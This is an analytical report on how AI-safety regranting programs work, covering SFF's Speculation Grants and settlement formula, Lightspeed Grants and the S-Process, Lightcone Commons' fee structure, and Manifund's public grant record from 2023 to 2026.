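| First-dollar value | $33,000 | $17,000 |
| Value per dollar granted | $0.66 | $0.17 |
| Settlement | $99,000 | $51,000 |
| New pot | $249,000 | $151,000 |

The two pots still total $400,000, but $49,000 has moved from Bob to Alice.

A speculator recovers the full amount of a grant if its first-dollar value times the normalizer is at least the size of the grant. With a normalizer of 3, evaluators must value the grant at a third of its size or more. Alice's grant easily met that threshold, and Bob's fell well short. When the settlement budget equals the money spent, as it does here, the threshold is also the average value per dollar of all the grants ($50,000 divided by $150,000), so speculators have to beat the average to increase their own budgets.

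A more generous donor lowers that standard. If Tallinn set the budget at $300,000, the normalizer would be 6 and a grant would need to be worth only a sixth of its size. Bob would end up with $202,000, slightly more than he started with, even though the evaluators thought his grant was poor.

So a growing pot is hard to interpret without knowing the settlement budget. Since 2022 the number of Speculators has doubled while their combined budget has grown fivefold, so the average pot has risen from about $200,000 to $500,000. Some of that growth may reflect good grants, and some may reflect Tallinn's willingness to expand the program. SFF leaves settlement values and individual pots out of its round announcements, so outsiders can't tell which Speculators the evaluators have agreed with. It also describes the whole procedure as a default that it may change.

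### What earns a bigger pot

SFF tells Speculators that the best way to increase their pots is to make grants that the next round's evaluators will value highly, so Speculators are in effect forecasting the evaluators' opinions. The evaluators often see a project only a few months after the early grant, before it has had time to achieve much. Each future settles only once, so the Speculator's pot stays the same if the project makes an important discovery or closes two years later.

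The calculation also ignores counterfactual impact. Evaluators value the dollars a project received whether or not anyone else would have funded it, so Speculators earn nothing extra for finding projects that a central funder would miss, and they can do well by backing organizations that the evaluators are known to like. In 2025 a policy center at RAND, a large American research institute, got $490,000 early and a final recommendation of $1,022,000. That grant probably settled well, but funders could have found RAND without a Speculator.

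Even so, agreement with later judges is better feedback than most regrantors get. The evaluators have more information than the Speculator had, and they are deciding where real money should go. They also change from round to round, which makes it harder for a Speculator to cater to particular people. A Speculator doesn't need to stick to projects that everyone likes, because SFF designed the main round to favor projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. In the 2025 round, for example, one of the three evaluator panels had only three members but accounted for $1,002,000 of the $1,014,000 recommended for PIBBSS.

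SFF also lets speculators spend their budgets on projects that the main round's evaluators are unlikely to value, and some seem to have done this early on. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* lists 24 grants worth $1.7 million from the speculators SFF selected in 2022, including $20,000 for a cave exploration society and a total of $190,000 for eight education groups, including schools and math circles. SFF did not publish who chose each grant, but the education total is close to Scott Aaronson's $200,000 budget. SFF cautions that individuals chose these grants, which may not fit its long-term vision. Speculators are volunteers who can't keep the money, so they may not care much whether their budgets grow, and the incentive is probably weak as well as imperfect.

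The settlement formula is also lopsided. As SFF describes it, a grant's value has an upper limit but can't fall below zero, however harmful the grant turns out to be. Suppose a $50,000 grant has a 40% chance of getting the highest possible value and a 60% chance of looking harmful in hindsight and settling at zero. At a normalizer of 3, a success returns $150,000, so the average return is $60,000. The Speculator's budget grows on average even though the grant will probably do harm. SFF could decline such a grant, since Speculators only recommend, but the formula would not discourage a Speculator from proposing it.

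Speculators can also end up judging their own grants. Of the nine evaluators whom SFF named in 2025, five were on its list of Speculators: Irene Solaiman, Nate Soares, Nell Watson, Bálint Gyevnár and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. SFF deals with this by excluding an evaluator's numbers when it values a grant that person made.

This prevents Alice from directly inflating the value of her own grant. But the evaluators discuss projects and revise their numbers during the round, so colleagues she persuades will still value the grant more highly. Those colleagues may also be her friends, or have early grants of their own for her to judge.

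The shared settlement budget creates another loophole. Alice can raise her own settlement by marking down Bob's project, because her numbers still count when SFF values his grant. If her markdown cuts the project's first-dollar value from $17,000 to $7,000, the normalizer rises from 3 to 3.75 and her settlement rises from $99,000 to about $124,000. She would have to misstate her views on which projects deserve money, and she would gain only a larger budget for recommendations. There is no sign that anyone has tried this. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits SFF with being unusually good at getting participants not to game the system and at shutting out those who do. Mowshowitz is an insider with four rounds of experience, but is willing to criticize the process in other respects.

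Careless numbers are probably a bigger problem than dishonest ones. Zach, who wrote *SFF is very suboptimal* after serving as an evaluator in 2026, doesn't recall reading a single application in full. Zach also thinks that several evaluators entered values that didn't reflect their views. One colleague's numbers implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the colleague changed them when Zach objected. (Another evaluator, who may be the person in question, replied that the numbers made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of the post.)

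An error of that kind would hardly affect settlements, which depend on the first dollars a project receives, but hurried reading could affect them substantially. Ethan confirmed that evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, so the value of a grant to an obscure project may depend on whether anyone chose to look at it closely.

### From fast lane to entry requirement

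Speculation Grants now also help determine which projects enter the main round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) guarantees a project a place only if a Speculator has approved a grant for it, and the application for the round doubles as a request for that grant. Evaluators can add a project that has no Speculation Grant, but they rarely do. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, according to SFF's rules for 2026.

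In the second half of 2023, only 10 of the 34 projects recommended in SFF's own round had early grants, compared with 82 of 88 in 2025. Among the recipients SFF listed, the median early grant fell from about $260,000 in 2023 to $40,000 in 2025.

Many of these small grants seem to have served mainly to get applicants into the main funding round. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, received $20,000 early and a final recommendation of $754,000, so it probably did not urgently need the first $20,000. More than half of the 2025 early grants were for $40,000 or less, and together they came to only $1.1 million. Early funding was more useful to people living on their grants. The researchers James Payor, John Wentworth and David Lorell received early grants of $210,000, $200,000 and $130,000, respectively. Each early grant was more than half of the final recommendation, and Payor's slightly exceeded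 it.

Zach complained that applicants now have to explain why they need money quickly even if they don't. Ethan replied that this question is optional, which is fairer to applicants but also shows that urgency is no longer a condition for an expedited grant. He added that speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. Applications for the main round were due April 22, and a grant had to be approved by May 6 to count for that round. The timing suggests that much of the money went to getting projects into the round, although applicants with urgent needs may also have applied near the deadline. SFF expected to announce the main round's recommendations in September 2026 and those of three smaller themed rounds by the end of November. The spring's early grants would settle only after the evaluators had finished.

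The requirement is a lenient filter because a project needs only one Speculator's approval. If each Speculator who reads a mediocre proposal has a 5% chance of approving it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one approves is 40% with ten readers and 87% with all forty. Mowshowitz reports that the main round in 2026 still had over 200 applications after SFF removed those without an initial endorsement, and that the process was "clearly breaking down." SFF has not said how many proposals the Speculators turned away, so the filter may still have saved the evaluators a lot of work.

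A lenient filter helps applicants. Letting in a weak project wastes little, perhaps $10,000 and some of the evaluators' time, and the larger funding decision still lies ahead. A Speculator with $400,000 could get forty unknown projects into the main round at $10,000 each. That would be a good use of a Speculator who knows the field well, even if most of the forty got nothing further. A lenient filter also lets Speculators back projects they are unsure about without risking much of their budgets.

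For other donors, however, the existence of a Speculation Grant has become a weak signal. In 2023 it usually meant that someone had been willing to commit a large sum before the main round, but now nearly every project in the round has one. The size of the grant is still informative. In 2025, projects with early grants of $200,000 or more received a median final recommendation of $516,000, compared with $160,000 for those that had received $40,000 or less, though part of that difference is because larger organizations need more money. Donors would also benefit from knowing which Speculator approved each grant, but SFF left that out of its 2025 announcement.

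## Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons

Two later programs, Lightspeed Grants (2023) and Lightcone Commons (2026), copied SFF's arrangement of individual grants alongside a larger round. In both, a panel of evaluators judges a batch of applications, and a few individuals can make urgent grants on their own in the meantime. Only the urgent grants are regranting in the strict sense.

Both programs come from Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong. Its chief executive, Oliver Habryka, had worked on grants for the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF for more than five years and thought both applicants and donors were poorly served. Applicants could wait months without news, so trying a small idea might take less time than getting it funded. Donors could fund their friends, build a foundation, or give to a fund and see little of what it did with the money. Habryka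 wanted to let donors read the applications and choose whose judgment to follow.

### The 2023 round

Lightspeed opened in early June 2023 with a planned budget of $5 million, most of it from Jaan Tallinn, and took applications until July 6. Individuals, charities and unincorporated projects could request between $5,000 and $5 million. Those without charity status could use Hack Club Bank as their fiscal sponsor.

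Habryka expected the application form to take one to two hours, and Lightcone held weekly video calls where people prone to procrastination could fill it in together. One reader doubted the estimate because the form asked individuals to budget for payroll and self-employment taxes, which can take more than two hours to calculate. Habryka advised people in that position to apply anyway.

Lightcone and the funders chose about five evaluators to judge the applications, selecting them for their general reasoning ability and for knowing many of the likely applicants or their references. Habryka called Lightspeed a kind of spinoff of SFF, but none of Lightspeed's evaluators served in SFF's previous round or its next one. Separate panels therefore judged anyone who applied to both programs, though Tallinn was the main donor to each program.

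Lightspeed promised an answer within 60 days, around the start of August. Applicants who explained why they needed money sooner could opt into a venture lane and get an answer within 14 days. One person could approve a venture grant without waiting for the panel. Lightcone had no venture budget of its own, so it let SFF's Speculators spend their existing balances on Lightspeed applicants. The panel would later value these grants and adjust the grantors' budgets, much as SFF does.

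### How the S-Process splits the money

Lightspeed used the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) S-Process to turn the panel's opinions into grants. According to SFF, the S stands for "simulation" because the software lets funders and evaluators try out many ways of delegating the money. Each evaluator's valuations of the projects determine the order in which that evaluator would spend a budget of any size. The software then goes through four steps.

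1. It spends each evaluator's budget in that evaluator's preferred order, as if nobody else were taking part.
2. It finds the dollars that several evaluators have given to the same project and refunds the duplicates. If four evaluators each give a project $1,000, each gets $750 back and the project receives $1,000.
3. It spends each evaluator's refund on whatever comes next in that evaluator's order.
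4. It repeats the second and third steps until the refunds reach zero or become very small.

Suppose evaluators A and B have $100,000 each, and both want project X to get $60,000. If they acted separately, X would get $120,000, twice what either wanted. The software refunds $30,000 to each evaluator, so X gets $60,000 and both have $30,000 more for their next choices.

Those next choices can overlap too. For example, after X, A might want to fund Y up to $50,000 and then Z up to $40,000, while B might want to fund Z up to $70,000 and then W.

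| Project | Total if A and B act separately | Total under the S-Process | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $120,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Y | $40,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Z | $40,000 | $70,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| W | $0 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

A and B both want Z to have its first $40,000, so they share that cost, and B pays the next $30,000 alone. The software reaches this split over several passes. A starts by putting $20,000 into Z and gets half of it back, then puts that $10,000 into Z and gets half of that back, and so on. In the end, A's $20,000 pays for half of Z's first $40,000.

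Under the S-Process, donors who want to fund the same project share its cost, so each has much less to gain by waiting for another to pay.

Habryka said the method relied on assumptions that were "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible." One is that each project's value is independent of what happens to the others. Evaluators' orders don't depend on how their colleagues are spending, so if Y and Z were two teams building the same tool, the software would still fund both.

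The software also does not give a project extra money when evaluators agree about it. If A and B independently formed the same high opinion of X, X may well deserve more than the $60,000 either of them had in mind, but the evaluators have to notice this themselves and raise their numbers.

The most important assumption is that donors state their preferences honestly. Suppose A likes X but leaves it out. B then pays the whole $60,000, and X is no worse off. A has $30,000 to spend on a fourth choice, while B can put less into Z and nothing into W. So a donor can still gain by letting others pay, though this now requires misstating a preference. Mowshowitz thinks people can't game the process without it being obvious. That is plausible for a panel of five who discuss the projects and know one another's opinions, but less certain for a large group of donors who have never met.

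### What the round produced

Lightspeed received about 600 requests, totaling about $150 million at the applicants' default amounts and $350 million at their maximums. Habryka found $15 million to $20 million of grants that met the standard he had used at SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, and guessed that he would have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time.

The round distributed about $10 million, twice the original budget. Some of the extra money arrived so late that Lightcone had to reverse rejections it had already sent. Even if every dollar went to a project on Habryka's list, the round left out between a third and a half of the funding Habryka would have granted. Other evaluators may have been stricter, but a rejection from Lightspeed was still weak evidence that a project was bad.

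More than 200 applicants, about a third of the total, opted into the venture lane while staying in the main round. On July 29, Lightcone emailed all of them to say that it would make no more venture grants and that any grant would now come from the main round. It expected to send decisions on August 14 and the money by the end of the month.

JJ Hepburn later said on the Effective Altruism Forum that decisions had taken much longer than expected, and thought it unwise to name a funder after speed, which every other funder fails at. Hepburn also found the S-Process an odd choice for a fast program, because it can't run until everyone has submitted their numbers, so one small delay can hold up the whole round. Still, Hepburn judged Lightspeed "really good over all" and wanted it to return. Applicants had known when to expect a decision, which Hepburn cared about more than the length of the wait.

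Habryka replied that Lightspeed had sent main-round decisions at the deadline or perhaps a week or two later, and that everyone in the venture lane had heard within two weeks whether they would get an urgent grant.

The surviving dates mostly support Habryka on the main round. Lightcone sent at least one decision on August 8. Someone who had applied on the first day would have waited about 63 days for an email sent then, or 69 for one sent on August 14. Someone who applied on the last day would have waited between 33 and 39 days. For a program that received 600 applications, missing a 60-day target by about a week is a small failure. (The August 8 email bounced, and its intended recipient, who wanted to monitor wastewater in Nigeria, heard nothing for months until posting a public comment to ask.)

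The record on venture grants is harder to defend. The July 29 email went out 23 days after applications closed, so any applicant who first heard back through it had waited well over 14 days. Habryka's account could still be right if the recipients had already been refused, but then there would have been little need to tell them that the time for venture grants was over.

### Why there was no second round

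Lightcone paid five evaluators $20,000 each, about 1% of the money they helped distribute. The larger cost was roughly eight months of staff time, much of it Habryka's, which he valued at about $700,000 a year. He estimated that Lightcone would need about $500,000 a year to keep running grant rounds.

Nobody offered to pay that. Donors had been willing to send grants through Lightspeed, but the program had no income of its own. Open Philanthropy told Lightcone that it would support only its work on LessWrong, and soon stopped funding that too. The FTX estate was also suing Lightcone, which Habryka said did not combine well with distributing millions of dollars. When an applicant asked about a second round, Habryka said there probably wouldn't be one and pointed to a prediction market that put the chance of one by the end of 2024 at 30%.

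This explanation comes from Habryka alone, but it fits what came next. Lightcone's next program charges donors a fee.

### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced a platform open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Funders pay 5% on top of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose recommendations they follow. At the full rate, a $20 million round would bring the platform $600,000, more than Habryka had wanted for a year of Lightspeed. The actual amount would probably be lower because the largest funders get a discount.

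Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million and planned to run another every three months. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money also supports Coefficient Giving, tentatively offered about $5 million, and two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund each planned to contribute about $2 million, and two individuals planned to contribute about $300,000 together.

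Donors other than Tallinn offered about $14.3 million, which met his condition. Without Moskovitz, the total would have been about $9.3 million, just short of the required amount. The platform was meant to bring in new donors, but its first round depended heavily on Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the field's largest existing donors. Mowshowitz expects that to change as employees of Anthropic and OpenAI become able to sell their shares, since many of them will have a lot to give and little time to decide where.

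#### Choosing whom to follow

Each funder on the platform makes an ordered list, as Lightspeed's evaluators did, but the list can contain evaluators as well as projects. A funder might follow one evaluator until that person's remaining recommendations look no better than another's, then divide the money between the two. Habryka thinks a funder who brings a trusted evaluator can finish in two or three hours. He expects choosing among unfamiliar evaluators to take about ten hours, and picking projects directly about 50.

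Funders share costs in proportion to what they are giving away that round. Suppose one funder is giving $3 million and wants a project to receive up to $100,000, while another is giving $1 million and wants it to receive up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Under an equal split, as in Lightspeed's procedure, the smaller funder would have paid $100,000 in all, a tenth of its budget. Proportional shares make it easier for small donors to join a round that includes Tallinn.

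Funders don't have to pay in advance. At the end of a round, every funder must approve the final list, and if one changes an amount, the others can change theirs. Those who approve have two months to pay, and Lightcone bars anyone who doesn't from all future rounds. The ban gives regular donors a good reason to pay, but it wouldn't help grantees if a funder went bankrupt, as FTX did. Lightcone says only that it would try to find replacements.

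Habryka named seven evaluators for the first round: Mowshowitz, Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Caleb Parikh, the writer Elizabeth Van Nostrand, and himself. Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky and Soares are also on SFF's list of Speculators. Parikh heads the Long-Term Future Fund and manages the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Habryka also published a wish list of people who had not yet agreed to join. Several of them, such as Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and the journalist Kelsey Piper, would bring experience from outside this group.

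The platform drops two of SFF's rules that strained the 2026 round. Projects no longer need an early grant to get full consideration, and evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise. It also imports proposals from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and grantmaking.ai, and evaluators can recommend projects that never applied.

#### Direct grantors

Lightcone Commons does regranting through its direct grantor program. A funder gives someone a budget for immediate grants, and the next round can refill it. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the round later allocates the project $50,000, $10,000 of that goes back into the grantor's budget and the project gets the other $40,000. If the round allocates the project nothing, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller.

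This rule is much simpler than SFF's settlement formula, and a grantor can work out the result without knowing how anyone else's grants did. On its own, it only restores what the grantor spent. A $10,000 grant returns $10,000 whether the project is valued at $10,000 or $500,000 in the round, so the rule doesn't reward grantors for finding exceptional projects. Habryka encourages funders to add money to the budgets of grantors whose picks do especially well, and to refund part of any grant that nearly made the cut, but each funder decides whether to do either.

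Funders also decide how much review these grants get. They can review each one themselves, have Lightcone's staff go through a simple checklist, or have the money sent as soon as possible on the grantor's decision alone. The last option involves less review than the Future Fund gave its regrantors' grants or than Manifund gives now. It suits a donor who knows the grantor well, but it leaves nobody responsible for noticing a conflict of interest before the money is sent.

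Habryka planned few direct grants for the first round. In later rounds, the goal is for most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks. If that happens, most grantees will enter Lightcone Commons through regranting, and the quarterly rounds will mostly add to grants that individuals have already made.

#### The first round and its critics

By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had chosen its first grants and posted a report on them. Habryka had expected grantees to receive their money within about a month of the decisions, so few of them can have had time to produce anything.

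Smaller funds have started using the platform too. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* is an entry form for a fund sponsored by Ought, which received the Future Fund's largest listed regrant in 2022. Applications sent through the form also enter the standard round. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026), Max Harms, who runs the Corrigibility Research Fund, planned to make very small grants on the platform for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. Harms had awarded $75,000 in prizes by the end of September and described the choices as based on a single person's perspective. A fund this small could hardly afford to build its own application system, so it gains more from a shared one than Tallinn does.

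The first complaint about Lightcone Commons came from a commenter on the announcement, who calculated that applicants would wait five months for a decision if they just missed a deadline and two months if they just made it. Habryka replied that only the first round needed a fixed closing date and that later waits should average closer to two months. Habryka hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, with typical decisions in two to three weeks, and expected Lightcone Commons to become the fastest funder of its size. In 2023, Habryka's team had needed about two months to complete the process.

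Habryka warned that sending grants to Russia and India was close to impossible. A reader in India pointed out that Indian law treats payment for services differently from a foreign donation, so Lightcone might be able to hire Indian researchers under contract instead. Habryka found this reasonable and promised to look into it. By November, Lightcone Commons' *Apply* page still listed both countries as places it probably couldn't send money.

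Another commenter asked how far Lightcone's staff would steer the money. The staff read each application as it arrives, rate it from one to five stars, and attach a score from Pangram, a tool that estimates whether a text was written by AI. Evaluators can ignore the ratings and scores, but they no longer have to look at every application, and they will naturally start with the highly rated ones. SFF at least assigned every application to one evaluator to investigate. On Lightcone Commons, an unfamiliar project with two stars might never reach anyone outside the staff. Since Habryka also selects the evaluators and serves as one, Lightcone has more influence over the results than its description of itself as neutral infrastructure suggests.

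Funders and evaluators cannot block each other's grants. Habryka wants people with opposing views to share the cost of whatever they agree on, and a veto would soon drive some of them away. The drawback, as with any regranting program, is that a project gets funded if one funder thinks it is excellent, even if ten others think it is harmful. Those ten can argue against it first, because funders see almost all the evaluations before they commit. Lightcone can also refuse to process a grant through its own nonprofit or company, but the funder could still pay the project directly.

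#### Paying evaluators by volume

Lightspeed paid its evaluators the same fee whatever they recommended. Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2% of the money they attract in a round, so one who attracts $5 million earns $100,000 and one who attracts $500,000 earns $10,000, even if both read the same applications. Lightcone Commons says this won't quite match industry salaries but is better than almost anything else in the nonprofit world.

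Evaluators' pay depends on how much money funders assign to them, so the fee rewards them for attracting funders but not for favoring expensive projects. Dividing $1 million among fifty small projects earns as much as giving it all to one. An evaluator earns more by sounding confident, by sharing the tastes of the richest donors, and by making the twentieth project on a list sound nearly as good as the first. An evaluator who tells a funder to wait for better projects loses the 2% fee on that money.

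Investment managers who charge a percentage of the money they handle face similar temptations, but their clients eventually see the returns. Here the funder may pay the fee years before anyone can tell whether a project was worth funding.

Mowshowitz's position is an example of this. On December 1, 2026, *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz and Balsa Research, 2026) promised readers advice on where to donate, with a focus on Lightcone Commons, in place of Mowshowitz's usual guide to nonprofits. Readers who join the platform and follow Mowshowitz's recommendations there also pay Mowshowitz 2%. Mowshowitz disclosed both the role and the fee in July and had published such guides for years before anyone paid for them this way, so there is no reason to doubt the enthusiasm is sincere. But donors deciding whether to use the platform should also ask someone it doesn't pay.

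A flat fee gives evaluators no reason to do more than the minimum. Habryka expects a new evaluator to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 each round, and SFF's evaluators were already skimming most of what they received. Volume pay gives evaluators a reason to write careful explanations, since funders can read them and move their money to a more convincing evaluator. Funders could keep that advantage and reduce the temptation to oversell by withholding part of the fee for two or three years and paying it only if they still thought the grants had been good.

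## Manifund's program and its public grant record, 2023 to 2026

Manifund publishes who made each regrant, who received it, the amount and usually the regrantor's reasons. The Future Fund did not name its regrantors, and SFF does not say which Speculator approved which grant, so Manifund's record is the best place to see how individuals spend a regranting budget.

### One grant from lead to payment

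In 2023 Joel Becker, one of Manifund's regrantors, heard about a biosecurity project with an October deadline. The applicants wanted to submit a proposal on far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can disinfect indoor air, to the British government. Becker had a conflict of interest and passed the lead to Gavriel Kleinwaks, a regrantor whose day job involved far-UVC. Kleinwaks talked to the applicants, saw a good chance of winning government support for little money, and committed $41,700 from a $50,000 budget. As Manifund recounted in its review of 2023, Kleinwaks wrote publicly that the project suited the program because it was urgent and small enough for one regrantor to fund in full.

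Other grants start with a proposal that someone posts on the site. People posted about 150 proposals in 2023. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund and writes as akrolsmir, spent half of a pot of money on them, but most regrantors preferred projects they had found themselves.

Once a regrantor commits, Manifund's staff review the grant. Manifund accepts any cause, and the money can go to charities, individuals or, after further checks, companies. It can't go to political campaigns, because Manifund is a US charity. The two refusals in the 2023 review happened only because the program had run out of money.

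The reviewer sometimes also funds the project. Chen wrote of AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI, that he was "excited to approve this project, and contribute a bit of funding myself." He gave $10,000 of the $97,000 that came from regrantors, so his money probably didn't decide whether the project went ahead, but a reviewer who hadn't just funded it would be better placed to look for problems.

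After the review, Manifund gets an agreement signed and pays the grantee, in under a week if the need is urgent.

Large donors can support Manifund's whole program, add to the budget of a regrantor they trust, or nominate one themselves. Manifund asks them to add 5% for its operations. On $2 million, that is $100,000, which would cover only a small part of the pay of the roughly two full-time staff listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

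### Who paid, year by year

The figure for 2024 and early 2025 in this table is the program's $5.1 million total minus the figures for the other two periods.

| | Money behind the program | Pots | Regrantors | Regranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.5 million from one donor, about $400,000 from Manifund's budget | Up to about $400,000 for five people, about $50,000 for the others | 16 | About $1.9 million |
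| 2024 and early 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | About $1.2 million |
| 2025 cycle | $2.25 million | $100,000 or more | 13 | $2.0 million |
| 2026 plan | Target of $2 million to $5 million | $50,000 to $200,000 | No cohort announced | None yet |

The program began when Manifund met an anonymous donor, whom it calls D, in May 2023. D had liked the Future Fund's regranting and wanted to fund some regrantors of their own. D chose five well-known people. Manifund thought five were too few and added 11 more with small budgets, which it paid for mostly from an SFF general support grant.

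Manifund had promised its regrantors more money than it had. The five larger pots, of about $400,000 each, came to $2 million but were backed by a pool of $1.4 million, and the 11 small pots came to about $550,000 but were backed by $400,000. This works as long as some regrantors spend little, and for most of the year they did. In the last weeks of December, three of the five regrantors with larger pots recommended more grants than their pool could cover. Manifund turned down two recommendations that it would have approved at any other time, and later apologized to the people who had expected the money.

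When it promoted the program in 2025, Manifund argued that regrantors can make firm offers because they know they have the money. That is true only if their budgets total no more than the money in the bank. Reflecting on expiry dates, Manifund also doubted that the best opportunities had all turned up in the last week of the year, and thought the regrantors could have made better grants, or the same ones sooner.

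One grant accounted for about a fifth of the regranting in 2023. Ethan Perez, a researcher who was supervising several alignment projects, told Leopold Aschenbrenner that the projects were short of money for computing. Aschenbrenner, previously on the Future Fund's team, approved $200,000 within days and another $200,000 two months later. Perez has since become a regrantor too.

D thought the grants were somewhat better than expected, but other donors didn't join D in funding regrantors. Manifund had hoped that good grants would persuade people to add to regrantors' budgets, but found that donors preferred to give to particular projects. Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed both turned down requests to fund regranting. The program had more willing regrantors than it could fund. In its application to Open Philanthropy, Manifund reported a waiting list of qualified regrantors and about one strong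 new applicant a week.

Manifund's regranting program seems to have shrunk in 2024, even as the charity behind it grew. Siviq, a site that reproduces tax filings, lists the charity's revenue as $3.04 million in 2023 and $4.22 million in 2024. Manifund had begun handling payments for other funders, including Scott Alexander's grants program, and regranting became a smaller part of its work. Manifund moved about $5.9 million in 2025 and $7.05 million in the first ten months of 2026, but a large part of these totals was not regranting. Of the 2026 money, $2.77 million came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which JueYan Zhang runs for several donors.

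In September 2026, Chen and Ellison (2026) disclosed in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* that Manifund had hired Ellison, the former head of Alameda Research, who went to prison for her part in the FTX fraud. She had worked there since July under the name Carol and had already built a tool that found several misregistered transactions in Manifund's database, involving five- or six-figure sums. One commenter replied that such a tool should be the minimum for this kind of job. Chen didn't say whether any of the transactions were regrants, but a single six-figure error would be large in a program that gives away $2 million a year.

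A few days later, Piancey (2026) reported on the hire and on a dispute with the bankrupt exchange in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*. The disputed sum is close to the charity's net assets at the end of 2024, which were $1.68 million. Donors have reason to follow the dispute because the charity holds their money until regrantors spend it.

### Plans for 2026

In 2026, Manifund asked donors for $2 million to $5 million. With $2 million, it planned to give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each and top up the budgets of those who made exciting grants. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 people with good records and $50,000 each to 20 others. Those initial budgets total $4 million, which would leave up to $1 million for top-ups.

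Manifund then published a different plan for the $2 million. *Who we'd like as regrantors* names 34 people and proposes a regranting budget of $50,000 for each, or $1.7 million in all. Spreading the money over more people makes sense if a regrantor's first grants are usually the best. Manifund's main argument for regranting depends on this assumption.

The 34 names are a wish list. Many had said yes, but Manifund did not yet know whether many others were interested. By early November, it does not seem to have announced a 2026 cohort or said it had raised the $2 million.

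Some individual grantmaking has continued in the meantime. Marcus Abramovitch, a regrantor since 2023, has led the $500,000 Falcon Fund on Manifund's site since April 2026. It mainly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide in about a week. By late September it had given $140,000 to five projects, an average of $28,000. Because its average grant is about twice the size of a typical regrant and it takes applications, the fund is closer to an open call with one judge than to regranting.

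### Regrantors with their own money

Manifund also wants some regrantors to fund part of their grants themselves. Many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI companies, who knew the field well but until recently couldn't easily sell their shares. Manifund now invites anyone with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 to become a self-funded regrantor. It handles the agreements and payments, and the donor can see proposals and exchange views with the other regrantors.

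Donors who give their own money are regranting only in a loose sense, since nobody has delegated the money to them. This is closer to ordinary giving with shared administration. These donors have more reason to be careful with the money, but a program that relied on them would exclude researchers who have good judgment but aren't wealthy, the people regranting was designed for.

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, ran the pilot. According to Manifund, Gao messaged Chen to ask for help with the logistics of microgrants, sent a document and launched the program the same day. Gao wanted unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support, and had no patience for the style of academic grant applications. By mid-2026 Gao had made ten grants of $10,000 each, mostly for technical AI safety. A fixed $10,000 grant suits a funder seeking risky ideas, because a bad choice loses little money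 and there is no budget to negotiate.

More of the money also now goes out as loans and investments. Manifund argues that a company will be more disciplined with an investment than with a grant, especially when the sum reaches six figures. Its main example is Zhang, who has invested $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon and lent $400,000 to Ink & Switch. Together these are worth more than half of what the 13 regrantors gave away in the 2025 cycle. Manifund also promotes purchase agreements, in which a donor promises to pay for a specific result, such as $10,000 for three long essays from the magazine The New Critic.

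If a company repays a loan or its shares are sold, Manifund usually returns the money to the regrantor's account. A profitable investment can therefore increase the regrantor's budget without anyone judging whether the project did any good, but the arrangement also gives the regrantor an interest in how the company does. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would instead donate its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its AI policy grants would stay independent of those companies' financial performance.

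Manifund had tried lending and investing on a smaller scale in 2023. Chen and another regrantor invested $40,000 from their regranting budgets in Lantern Bioworks, a company developing a bacterium meant to prevent cavities. Manifund lent $300,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which was temporarily short of cash, and $300,000 to AltX, Abramovitch's trading firm. It earned a return on both loans, but the AltX loan was still a strange use of a charity's money, since Abramovitch was one of its own regrantors and $300,000 was about a third of its net assets at the end of that year.

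### Where the money went in the 2025 cycle

Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors to 201 projects as of July 2026. The 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, accounts for 146 of those grants, totaling $1.98 million to 88 projects. That cycle's mean grant was about $13,600, and its median was between $6,000 and $7,000. The breakdown below is calculated from the dashboard's rounded amounts.

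| Size of grant | Grants | Total | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $5,000 | 54 | $93,000 | 5% |
| $5,000 to $9,999 | 28 | $164,000 | 8% |
| $10,000 to $49,999 | 54 | $881,000 | 44% |
| $50,000 or more | 10 | $845,000 | 43% |

These grants are much smaller than the Future Fund's. Grants under $50,000 made up about 57% of the money Manifund's regrantors gave away in this cycle, compared with roughly 6% at the Future Fund. Some of the difference comes from the size of regrantors' budgets, since someone with $100,000 can't approve a $2 million grant. But Manifund also asks for small grants, and suggested $5,000 to $50,000 when it announced the 2025 program. Six grants were above that range, and they made up a third of the money.

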